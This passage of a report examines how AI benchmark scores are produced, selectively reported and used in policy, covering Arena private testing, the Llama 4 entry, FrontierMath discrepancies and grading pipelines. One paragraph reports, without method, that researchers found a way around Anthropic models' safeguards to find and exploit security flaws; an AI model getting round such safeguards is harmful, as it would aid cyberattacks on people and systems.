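Some critics think the gap in months is the wrong figure for policy even when it is accurate. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that officials considering a slowdown need to know what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. Chinese progress that comes from domestic talent, chips and data would continue, but progress that comes from distilling or stealing American models might slow too. An eight-month lag could disappear in eight months or last for years, depending on the mix, which no benchmark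 measures. This also weakens Sacks's argument, which assumes that China would continue at the same speed.

### The June 2026 order

The most drastic US government decision about AI models in 2026 was not based on a published benchmark comparison. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

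According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), which summarizes Lutnick's letter seen by Reuters, the government feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models and that someone might commit cyberattacks with them. Anthropic complained that the government had given no specific details of its concern, in a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

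According to press reports cited by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the trigger was an American company telling senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, a user could use the models to find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them.

No benchmark score is among these reasons. If the press reports are right, a test of Anthropic's safeguards played a part, but the models' rank against their rivals did not. Scores may have mattered indirectly, because officials would worry less about a way around a model's safeguards if the model was bad at hacking. The order may also have had motives unrelated to testing. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) described it as an escalation of a growing conflict between Anthropic and the Trump administration.

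The export-control order came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the executive order asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme, emphasizing cybersecurity, for developers to work with the government before a wider release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) put "voluntary" in quotation marks because the June export-control order had shown that the government could impose such controls at once. Both measures respond to what a model can do for an attacker, and officials would learn little about that from a leaderboard rank. The export-control order did change the competition, however, by removing the leading American model, which probably helped Zhipu's shares.

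### India's missing scores

Indian officials face a more basic problem, because most of the developers they fund have published no benchmark scores. By February 2026, the government's IndiaAI Mission had chosen 12 companies and academic groups to build models based on Indian data. Agarwal and Jain (2026) looked for these groups' results in eight fields, from general reasoning to Indian languages, in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. Avinash Agarwal is a senior official at the authority that runs India's national identity system, and Vridhi Jain was an intern there.

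Only one of the 12, Sarvam AI, had published scores across several fields. Two had published a few, and Agarwal and Jain found none for the other nine in the fields they studied. They ran no tests themselves and relied on scores that developers or leaderboards had reported by August 2026.

| Benchmark | Best leading model | Best mid-sized model | Best Indian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | not reported | not reported | 98.6 |
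| MMLU (general knowledge) | not reported | not reported | 90.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 91.6 | not reported | 81.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1 | 87.2 | 78.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 46.0 | 11.2 |

All the Indian scores in the table are for Sarvam-105B. The tests in the first two rows are so easy for current models that the leading developers no longer report them, so a minister who saw only those rows might wrongly think that India had caught up. The gap appears on the harder tests, and no Indian developer had reported a score on ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3.

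The comparison with mid-sized models is harsher on Sarvam-105B than it looks, because the mid-sized scores come from Inkling, which uses about 41 billion parameters for each piece of text it produces, while Sarvam-105B uses about 10 billion. Agarwal and Jain warn that their mid-sized group is mixed and that the number of parameters used is a rough guide to computing needs.

They mainly argue that a missing score doesn't show a lack of ability, because a group may have a good model that it never tested or results that it never published. They propose an index that rates each field on how standardized its tests are, how many developers take part, whether outsiders verify the results and how well the country is represented. They call the index exploratory. It would help a ministry tell a weak model from an untested one, although a missing score is still some evidence of weakness, because a developer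 with an excellent score has a strong reason to publish it.

Benchmarks do not seem to have determined which groups got the money. The mission's 2025 call for proposals favored models trained on Indian data and suited to the country's languages and society, and a global ranking measures neither. Agarwal and Jain want any assessment of publicly funded AI programs to consider whether developers disclose their benchmark results. If India made disclosure a condition of funding, benchmarks would affect policy there more directly than they have in Washington. Developers would then have a reason to train for the listed tests, so the ministry would need some that developers could not see in advance.

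## How selective reporting changes the picture

Most of the Indian groups in Agarwal and Jain's survey published no scores. Large developers publish many, but they choose which. A company can choose which versions of its model, which benchmarks and which rivals to include, so a table can make the model look better than it is even when every figure is accurate. The effect of choosing among versions is the easiest to work out because it follows from ordinary statistics.

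### The best of many tries

Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants of a model. Their scores will still differ, because each depends partly on luck, such as which questions came up or which visitors voted. The standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of these chance errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5σ above the true value on average, and the highest of 27 about 2σ above it. The chance that none of 27 variants scores more than 1σ above its true value is about 1%.

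On Arena, σ depends on the number of votes. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon had a margin of error of 10 points after 4,273 votes, which corresponds to a σ of about 5. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes for a listing, and with that many votes σ would be about 11.

| Variants tested | Average gain from publishing the best | With 1,000 votes each (σ = 11) | With 4,300 votes each (σ = 5) |
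|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 points | 11 points |

A gain of 22 points raises a model's expected share of votes against a previously equal model from 50% to about 53%. That is a small difference to a user, but 22 points is twice the 11-point gap between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's best model in November.

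Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. If the variants' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the luck, the observed scores have a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the best of 27 scores about 31 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is luck, and the rest is real because the company has found one of its better models.

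### Private tests on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how companies tested models on Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. They used records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. The public records leave out unreleased models, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

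Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it launched Llama 4, and ten from Google. Amazon had seven, according to The Decoder. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate ranking for image understanding. Singh and colleagues found none from university laboratories. A developer could withdraw any variant, and Arena published no scores for models that stayed unreleased.

Asking a model who made it can misidentify it. Several systems that Arena itself was testing responded that they were ChatGPT, and Singh and colleagues had to reassign them. The count could also be too low for companies that launched nothing in those three months. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* published at the NeurIPS conference attributed the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

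Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say the study grew out of a complaint in November 2024 that Arena was showing voters a Cohere model less often than its rivals.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied having an undisclosed policy that favored a few companies. It said that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That count probably includes the variants that Singh and colleagues submitted as experiments, since they write that Cohere had never tested privately before.

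In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several variants, which suggests the existing rules did not do so. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* now includes that statement. A small developer reading the 2024 rules could have known that private tests existed without realizing it could run 27 of them.

### How much the tests could add

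Nobody outside Arena and the companies knows the private scores, so Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with simulations and a small experiment.

The paper's main simulation took an imaginary family of models with an average rating of 1200 and published only the best one. The paper reports the resulting gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. By the arithmetic above, those gains require standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, far more than the random error in a real Arena score, so most of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences in quality.

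LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects on the same grounds. It points out that the size of the gain depends entirely on a spread the researchers chose, and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena ran its own simulation from real votes and got a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The bell-curve estimate for that case is about 14 points, which makes LMArena's figure more plausible than the 100-point figure, which is implausible.

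LMArena called the 11-point advantage minimal, but it would have been enough to close the November gap between Argon and Meta's best model. LMArena is right that the advantage fades, because visitors keep voting after the release and the new votes are not selected for luck. If a model brings 3,000 lucky test votes and then collects 2,000 new ones, an 11-point advantage shrinks to about 7. After 9,000 new votes, it is below 3. But reporters write about a model's rank in its first days, when the advantage is largest.

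Singh and colleagues submitted the same small Cohere model to Arena twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the scores did not conflict because their margins of error overlapped. LMArena was right, and two identical models with these margins would typically score about 12 points apart by chance. But the reply doesn't address the complaint that a company allowed to publish only the higher score would gain four places without having a better model.

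They also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is more than twice its standard deviation, so it probably reflects a real difference as well as luck.

### Votes as training data

Private tests also give developers data. A developer that serves its own model to Arena sees every request that visitors send to that model, and more variants mean more requests. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of Arena's requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models received a combined 29.7%.

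LMArena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight ones such as Llama, and put the correct share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figures add up to nearly the same share, 38.6%, with 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that share is fair. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

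To test whether Arena data would help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. A language model then judged their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
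|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training a model on Arena data more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve its general knowledge. LMArena replied that this was not evidence about Arena itself, because the test used fixed requests and no human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's, with a correlation of 98.6%. That correlation comes from models in general, though, and might be weaker for a model trained on Arena's own data. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps a model answer Arena-style requests, but it is unknown how much this would raise the model's Arena score with human voters, or how much of the data the large companies used.

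Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can affect the ranking because the requests change over time. In their simulation, four models competed first mainly on one kind of task and then mainly on another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order because its rating was still based on the earlier tasks.

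### The Llama 4 entry

In the best-known case of selective reporting on Arena, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second in April 2025, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had labeled the model experimental, but many people assumed it was the Llama 4 model they could download. The released version lacked the lively, emoji-filled answers that Arena's voters had liked.

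Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Arena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where, according to The Decoder, the model did much worse. More votes would not have corrected this error, as they would a lucky score, because visitors were voting on a different model from the one they could download.

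Meta's staff have given different explanations for the wider doubts about Llama 4's scores. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed other people's failure to reproduce the scores to differences between cloud services. Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged" and that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results." Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved." LeCun was leaving to found his own company and had no need to protect Meta, but his account fits what Arena had already found.

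A launch table can mislead readers by combining scores from different variants of a model. In an invented example, one variant scores 80% on coding and 70% on mathematics, and another scores 72% and 79%. If the table lists 80% and 79%, both scores are real, but no customer can get both from one model.

### What Arena has changed

Arena has since adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues asked for. A developer that has a model ranked shortly before release must now confirm in writing that it is identical to the public version, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This rule would have caught the Llama 4 entry. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

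In its reply, LMArena had offered to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It introduced a broader rule on 18 September 2025, recorded in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Any model tested anonymously before release now carries a "preliminary" tag until it receives enough fresh votes, though Arena doesn't say how many are enough. Next to each model's rank, Arena now also shows the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow.

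Arena has not adopted the most important recommendation, which was to publish every private score and forbid companies to withdraw one. Companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any model before its release. Arena sets no public limit on the number of variants beyond what its system can handle. A reader who sees a new model in first place can't tell whether it was the company's only entry or the best of 27.

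Arena's treatment of leading models is less clear. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still mentioned showing new and leading models to voters more often. The current policy drops that example but still allows adjustments that improve users' experience.

### Luck at the top of public leaderboards

A ranking can overstate how good its top model is even if every developer submits only one model and publishes the result, because the model in first place is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect, known as the winner's curse, on 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, on which 173 models had attempted 500 software tasks.

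1. They drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. They ranked all 173 models again on those tasks.
3. They checked how far the new winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeded the same model's score on all 500.
4. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess and multiplied it by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a score on 500 tasks contains less luck than a score on 268.

Two models tied for first with 79.2%. Subtracting the estimated excess of 0.9 percentage points lowers their score to 78.3%. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven.

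At 79.2%, a single score on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If 13 equally good models had independent errors, the best score would therefore be about 3 points above its model's true level by chance, not 0.9. The real figure is smaller because the models tend to fail the same tasks, so a difficult set of tasks lowers all their scores without giving any model an advantage.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method assumes that the tasks are a random sample of a larger set, but relaxing that assumption changed the corrections little on SWE-bench.

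Small excesses matter because new records often beat old ones by small margins. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, with a median rise of 0.8 points, and seven of the 13 rises were smaller than the estimated excess. A headline about any of those seven would have reported a lead that might not exist. However, the excess does not build up from one record to the next. If every record is about 0.9 points too high, the difference between the first and last records of the year is still roughly right.

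The order at the top was also uncertain. In the repeated draws, the two leaders each finished first about 30% of the time, and the third-ranked model did so 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the same top tier. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the top tier contained more than one model.

Keeping the test questions private does not help, because luck affects private tests too. Adding tasks does help, but the excess shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it from 0.9 points to 0.3 would take about 4,500 tasks instead of 500. The correction also covers only the models on the leaderboard. If a company tried 20 variants internally and submitted the best, they would count as one entry under Xu and colleagues' method.

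### Which scores developers publish

Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, and *GardenBench* (2026) describes it as conventional for them to publish those on which a model does well and not disclose weaker results. Outsiders see only the published results, so the practice is hard to measure even when they suspect it.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 models and settings on 148 benchmarks. That is about 15 scores per model, or 10.3% of the more than 52,000 there would have been if developers had reported every benchmark for every model. In a comparable collection of 14 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, 64.2% of possible scores were available.

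Developers often have good reasons for not reporting a score. The benchmark may not have existed when the model came out, or it may include images that the model can't process, and no one would expect a developer to run all 148 benchmarks. But a company with so many to choose from can easily find 15 that suit its model, and a reader who wants to compare two models may find that their developers reported largely different tests.

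The reported scores are still informative, even though developers choose which ones to report. Lin and Lin hid some benchmarks and tried to predict how models ranked on them from the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.80 when they used a selection of ten benchmarks and 0.84 when they used every available one. The test covered only published scores, however, so it provides no evidence about results that developers kept to themselves.

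Lin and Lin also found that adding copies of a benchmark to a combined ranking, with every entry counted equally, moved models by about two places on average. When a developer reports four similar coding tests, readers who simply count wins get a similarly distorted picture. Lin and Lin's method gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, which cut the average movement to 0.6 places.

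A simpler safeguard is to look at the tests that rival developers also chose. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined the release reports for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and three Chinese models, and kept only benchmarks that appeared in at least two of them. This removes tests that favor a single model but not tests that every company trains for, since those are the most likely to appear in several reports.

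Ho and colleagues provide the best evidence against widespread selective reporting. If companies tuned their models to the benchmarks they advertise, or published only flattering scores, models should look more capable on advertised benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues estimated every model's capability twice, once from nine advertised benchmarks and once from ten unadvertised ones. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard.

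Models looked better on the advertised benchmarks by 0.12 units, which is two to three months of progress. Ho and colleagues then split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. It did so 22% of the time on average, and between 10% and 37% depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale, so the gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

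With only 19 benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It found a gap of 0.12 units, and chance would produce a gap that large 22% of the time. This implies, very roughly, a margin of error of 0.2 to 0.3 units, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 0.3 or 0.4 units. Advertised benchmarks are unlikely to overstate models by a full year of progress, which would be 0.55 units, but they could overstate them by 0.2 units, which is the entire spread among the ten best models in the study. A real gap of 0.2 units would have failed to reach significance about half the time or more.

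The definition of "advertised" probably also hid part of any effect. A benchmark counted as advertised if any of eight companies had ever reported a score on it, so one that only Meta had publicized would count as advertised for Anthropic's models too, although Anthropic had no particular reason to tune for it. A more precise analysis would compare each company's results on the benchmarks it had reported with its results on those it had left out.

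### Which rivals appear in the table

A company can also make its model look better by comparing it with weaker competitors or by reporting poor scores for them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that whoever presents a new model usually picks the competitors and often retests them alongside it. It cites an attempt by Chandak and colleagues to replicate seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning, a training method, had improved models' reasoning. The attempt did not reproduce the improvements, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the original models than earlier tests had found.

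Zhipu's launch of GLM-5 on 11 February 2026 is an example of leaving competing models out of a comparison. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) reports Zhipu's own scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| GLM-5 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.4% |

Zhipu left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the newest models from two of these rivals. Opus 4.6 had been on Arena's leaderboards since 6 February, so Zhipu had at least five days to add it. The company may have finished its table before then, and running a new model through every test takes time, but it could have mentioned the newer models in a note.

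On this benchmark the omission probably made little difference. CAISI later measured Opus 4.6 at 79% in its own setup, close to GLM-5's score, and Zhipu's table already had an Anthropic model ahead of GLM-5. The gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 was clearer in Arena's votes. GLM-5 entered the text leaderboard with 1452 points, ranking first among open-weight models and eleventh overall. Opus 4.6 had 1503 points that March, which implies it would win about 57% of votes against GLM-5.

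## How different test setups produce different scores

The 1.2-point gap between GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified could come from differences between the models or in how Zhipu and CAISI each ran the test. Testers using the same questions can get different scores for the same model if they allow it different amounts of computation, different tools or a different number of tries, or if they grade its answers differently.

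Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and described a score as the output of five steps:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the set of questions, and P turns each question into a prompt. I is the run in which the model m answers, under limits on length and computation. E finds the answer in the model's text and grades it, and A combines the grades into one number. The tester controls all five steps, and changing any of them can change the score even when the model stays the same.

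### The o3 and o3-mini scores

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, The Decoder reported. Most rivals scored around 2%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). Epoch AI, which developed FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding, published its own test of the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI reported over 32% and Epoch AI reported 11%.

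o3's scores differed partly because OpenAI used one name for two models. In December, ARC Prize tested a preview version on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of abstract puzzles, and measured 76% with limited computation and 88% with much more. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was a different one. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reported that OpenAI said it had tuned o3 for speed. Although ARC Prize had verified the December scores itself, they could still mislead a customer who assumed that the preview was the product.

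OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the December launch that the company scored over 25% in internal tests with aggressive computation settings. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why its scores for o3 and o3-mini differed from OpenAI's: a more powerful internal harness, more computation, and a different set of problems. OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

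The difference in problem sets probably explains only part of the o3-mini gap. Solving 32% of 180 problems means solving about 58. If the larger set included all 58 and o3-mini failed every problem that Epoch AI had added, it would still have scored 58/290, or 20%. Epoch AI later made ten problems public and left them out of its tests. Even if all ten were among the 58 that o3-mini solved, its score would be about 17%, well above 11%. The Python tool that OpenAI mentioned does not explain the gap either, since Epoch AI also lets models run Python. The harness and the computation are therefore the most likely causes of most of the gap.

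In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on the text a model could read and write per problem tenfold, to a million, because models were increasingly running out of tokens. Its April test of o3 had used the old limit of about 100,000 tokens, so it may have underestimated what o3 could do with a higher limit. OpenAI's figure, on the other hand, overstated what a customer would get from the released model.

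OpenAI disclosed some of this for o3-mini. It called its numbers provisional and explained that the chart above them showed performance without tools. A careful reader could have seen that the 32% and the chart came from different setups, but not how much computation OpenAI had used. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes the model's performance outside the benchmark as surprising, since it could not solve a single recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

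### Effort settings

On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum. Artificial Analysis also found large differences between the lowest and highest settings of other models, with 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. On the previous version of the index, the differences were 20 points for Sonnet and 10 for Sol. The new version contains harder tasks, which probably gave the models more to gain from extra computation.

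These ranges are much larger than the gaps between companies. Opus 5.5 leads Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, by 8 points on the index, but a chart that showed Opus at low effort and Argon at high effort would put Argon 15 points ahead. A company is unlikely to understate its own model's score this way, but it could test a rival's model at the default setting and its own at the maximum.

The highest setting does not always score best, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. When a company picks the best setting separately for each benchmark, as OpenAI did in its launch table, luck raises its scores somewhat, as it does when the company tests several variants. A customer usually has to choose a setting before knowing which will work best.

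### Number of attempts

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on another try. If its chance of success on each try is p and the tries are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try will solve it at least once in ten tries 65% of the time. A score that counts any success out of ten can therefore be several times as high as a score from a single try.

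Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set, once by hand on the ChatGPT website and once through its usual harness. The model solved six of the 48 problems each time, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It solved only four problems in both runs and eight in at least one, which would be a score of 17%.

Counting a model as successful if any of its runs succeeds can show researchers what the model might be able to do, but identifying the successful run requires an answer key. A customer who runs the model ten times on an unsolved problem has to work out which answer, if any, is right. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, as with some programming tasks, and hard for most legal or medical questions.

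Some setups build in repeated attempts without needing an answer key. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers take persistent searching to find on the web. According to *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model trained at Amazon, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI tested recent models on BrowseComp with a "discard-all" method. Whenever the model's working memory fills up, the software running the test clears it and the model starts again from the original question. Chang and colleagues think this raises the score by using more computation, so they gave their own model one attempt with a fixed budget. Customers can also use the discard-all method, because the model itself decides when it has found the answer, but they pay for the extra searching.

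### Tools

A calculator, a programming language or a search engine can change what a test measures. Epoch AI lets models look up mathematics papers during FrontierMath, since its problems are not public. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem no model had solved before, but that it seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it take a shortcut. Mathematicians also search the literature, so this is a fair way to solve a problem, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have worked out the missing steps by itself.

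Companies do not always make clear whether a model could use tools. The Indian developer Sarvam listed its model's result on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems, as "88.3 (96.7)" in a row labeled "w/Tools", without explaining which number was which. Chang and colleagues assumed that 88.3 was the score without tools and used it in their own comparison. The difference of 8.4 points equals about two and a half problems and is larger than most of the gaps between models in that comparison.

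### The harness

A harness can raise a score by helping the model keep track of its work, as the provider adapter did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Chang and colleagues measured a similar effect on BrowseComp. Their harness let the model write its findings in a scratchpad, so it didn't have to keep every page it read in working memory. When they turned this feature off, the same model scored 10.7 points lower.

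On another benchmark, Tau2-Bench, the harness includes a second AI model. The tested model works as a customer service agent for a shop, an airline or a telecom company, and the second model plays the customer. Chang and colleagues ran four models with three different Claude models as the customer and kept the tasks, tools and grading the same. These are the results for the shop:

| Tested model | Sonnet 4 as customer | Sonnet 4.5 as customer | Sonnet 5 as customer |
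|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air (an early version) | 69.1% | 84.6% | 86.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 68.2% | 82.2% | 86.4% |
| INTELLECT-3 | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.0% | 74.8% | 80.7% |

GLM-4.5-Air gained 23.7 points when Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4 as the customer, moving from 11 points behind INTELLECT-3 to 5 points ahead. All four models scored highest with Sonnet 5, perhaps because it gave clearer answers or made fewer mistakes when playing the customer.

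Rankings were steadier than scores. The four models ranked in the same order with every customer in the telecom tasks, and Rufus-Air always came first in the shop tasks, though by only 0.2 points with Sonnet 5 as the customer. In the airline tasks, Nemotron led with two of the customers and Rufus-Air with the other. A table that used the same customer for every model would therefore usually get the order about right, but one that took each model's score from a different report could be wrong by more than 20 points.

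### Changes to the benchmark

In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% on FrontierMath's first three tiers and 39.6% on Tier 4. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% on the same tiers, according to Mantell and Stewart. Fable 5 was a stronger model, but its scores came from the corrected version of the benchmark, on which models scored higher across the board and ranked in a similar order.

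Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers and removed five, so about 43% of the originals were flawed. If no model could get credit for a flawed problem, GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% would mean it solved about 91% of the sound ones. If the flaws made no difference, it would still have scored 52.4% on the corrected version. The actual effect of the flaws is somewhere between these two cases, so a reader who sees only the rise from 52.4% to 87% cannot tell how much of it came from a better model.

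Small corrections can also matter when a test has few questions. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported faults in two of the 48 problems, and GPT-5.2 at high effort deserved credit for both. Those two problems were worth about 4 percentage points.

Version changes are harder to notice when a company copies a score from someone else's report. Multi-challenge tests how well a model follows instructions over a long conversation. Its owner replaced the AI judge and 54 of the questions in February 2026. Chang and colleagues found OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B listed at 58.29 in a report by Nvidia and at 45.34 on the owner's revised leaderboard. The new version may explain the 13-point difference, but they did not test this. A company whose own model scored 50 could accurately cite the leaderboard to show its model ahead of GPT-OSS-120B, even though Nvidia's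 figure would put it behind.

A tester may also leave out some tasks. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, the ones it had validated on its own computers. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 would be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. The omission would matter little in a comparison with a model that scored 50%, but it could reverse a 2-point lead.

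### Grading

Berriche and colleagues found the largest differences in how testers collect and grade answers. They ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total, first with each benchmark's original setup and then with one harness for all eight.

On one task, the original setup ignored any answer that the grading program could not read. The program could read only two of the 1,000 answers from Google's open-weight Gemma-4. Both were right, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. If the unreadable answers had counted as wrong, it would have scored 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of the model, which scored 70.9% with the common harness.

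Testers can grade a multiple-choice test by having the model write an answer and finding the chosen letter in the text, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce each option and taking the most likely one. On RedSage-Bench, a test of cybersecurity knowledge, the choice of method reversed the ranking of two models.

| Model | Written answer | Most likely option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
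| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |

Test settings can also cause failures unrelated to a model's knowledge. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens, but Microsoft's cloud service rejects any request with a limit below 16. Every request to GPT-5.4 failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because the grading program matched a few error messages to the right answers by chance. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

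The largest effects are not typical. Berriche and colleagues compared three ways of reading the same RedSage-Bench answers. The choice changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight models it affected was 1.3 points. Switching between scoring a model's written answer and scoring the option it rated most likely changed the median affected model's score by 2.8 points. A poor setup changes most models' scores little but drops a few close to zero, which testers can often spot when the model is known to be capable.

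With the common harness, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The exception was GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models in the study, which never moved more than one place. On a 100-question computer security test, all four models that their makers had specialized for cybersecurity fell three to seven places. A company that bought one of them because of its rank might have done better with a general model. The study covers only ten models and one field, and its common harness relied on an AI judge and other choices that Berriche and colleagues call debatable.

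Scores can vary even more when grading the answers requires a judge's opinion. When xAI launched Grok 4, the company itself graded the model's answers to the US mathematical olympiad. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* criticized the lack of transparency and noted that the practice was common.

### Servers and failed requests

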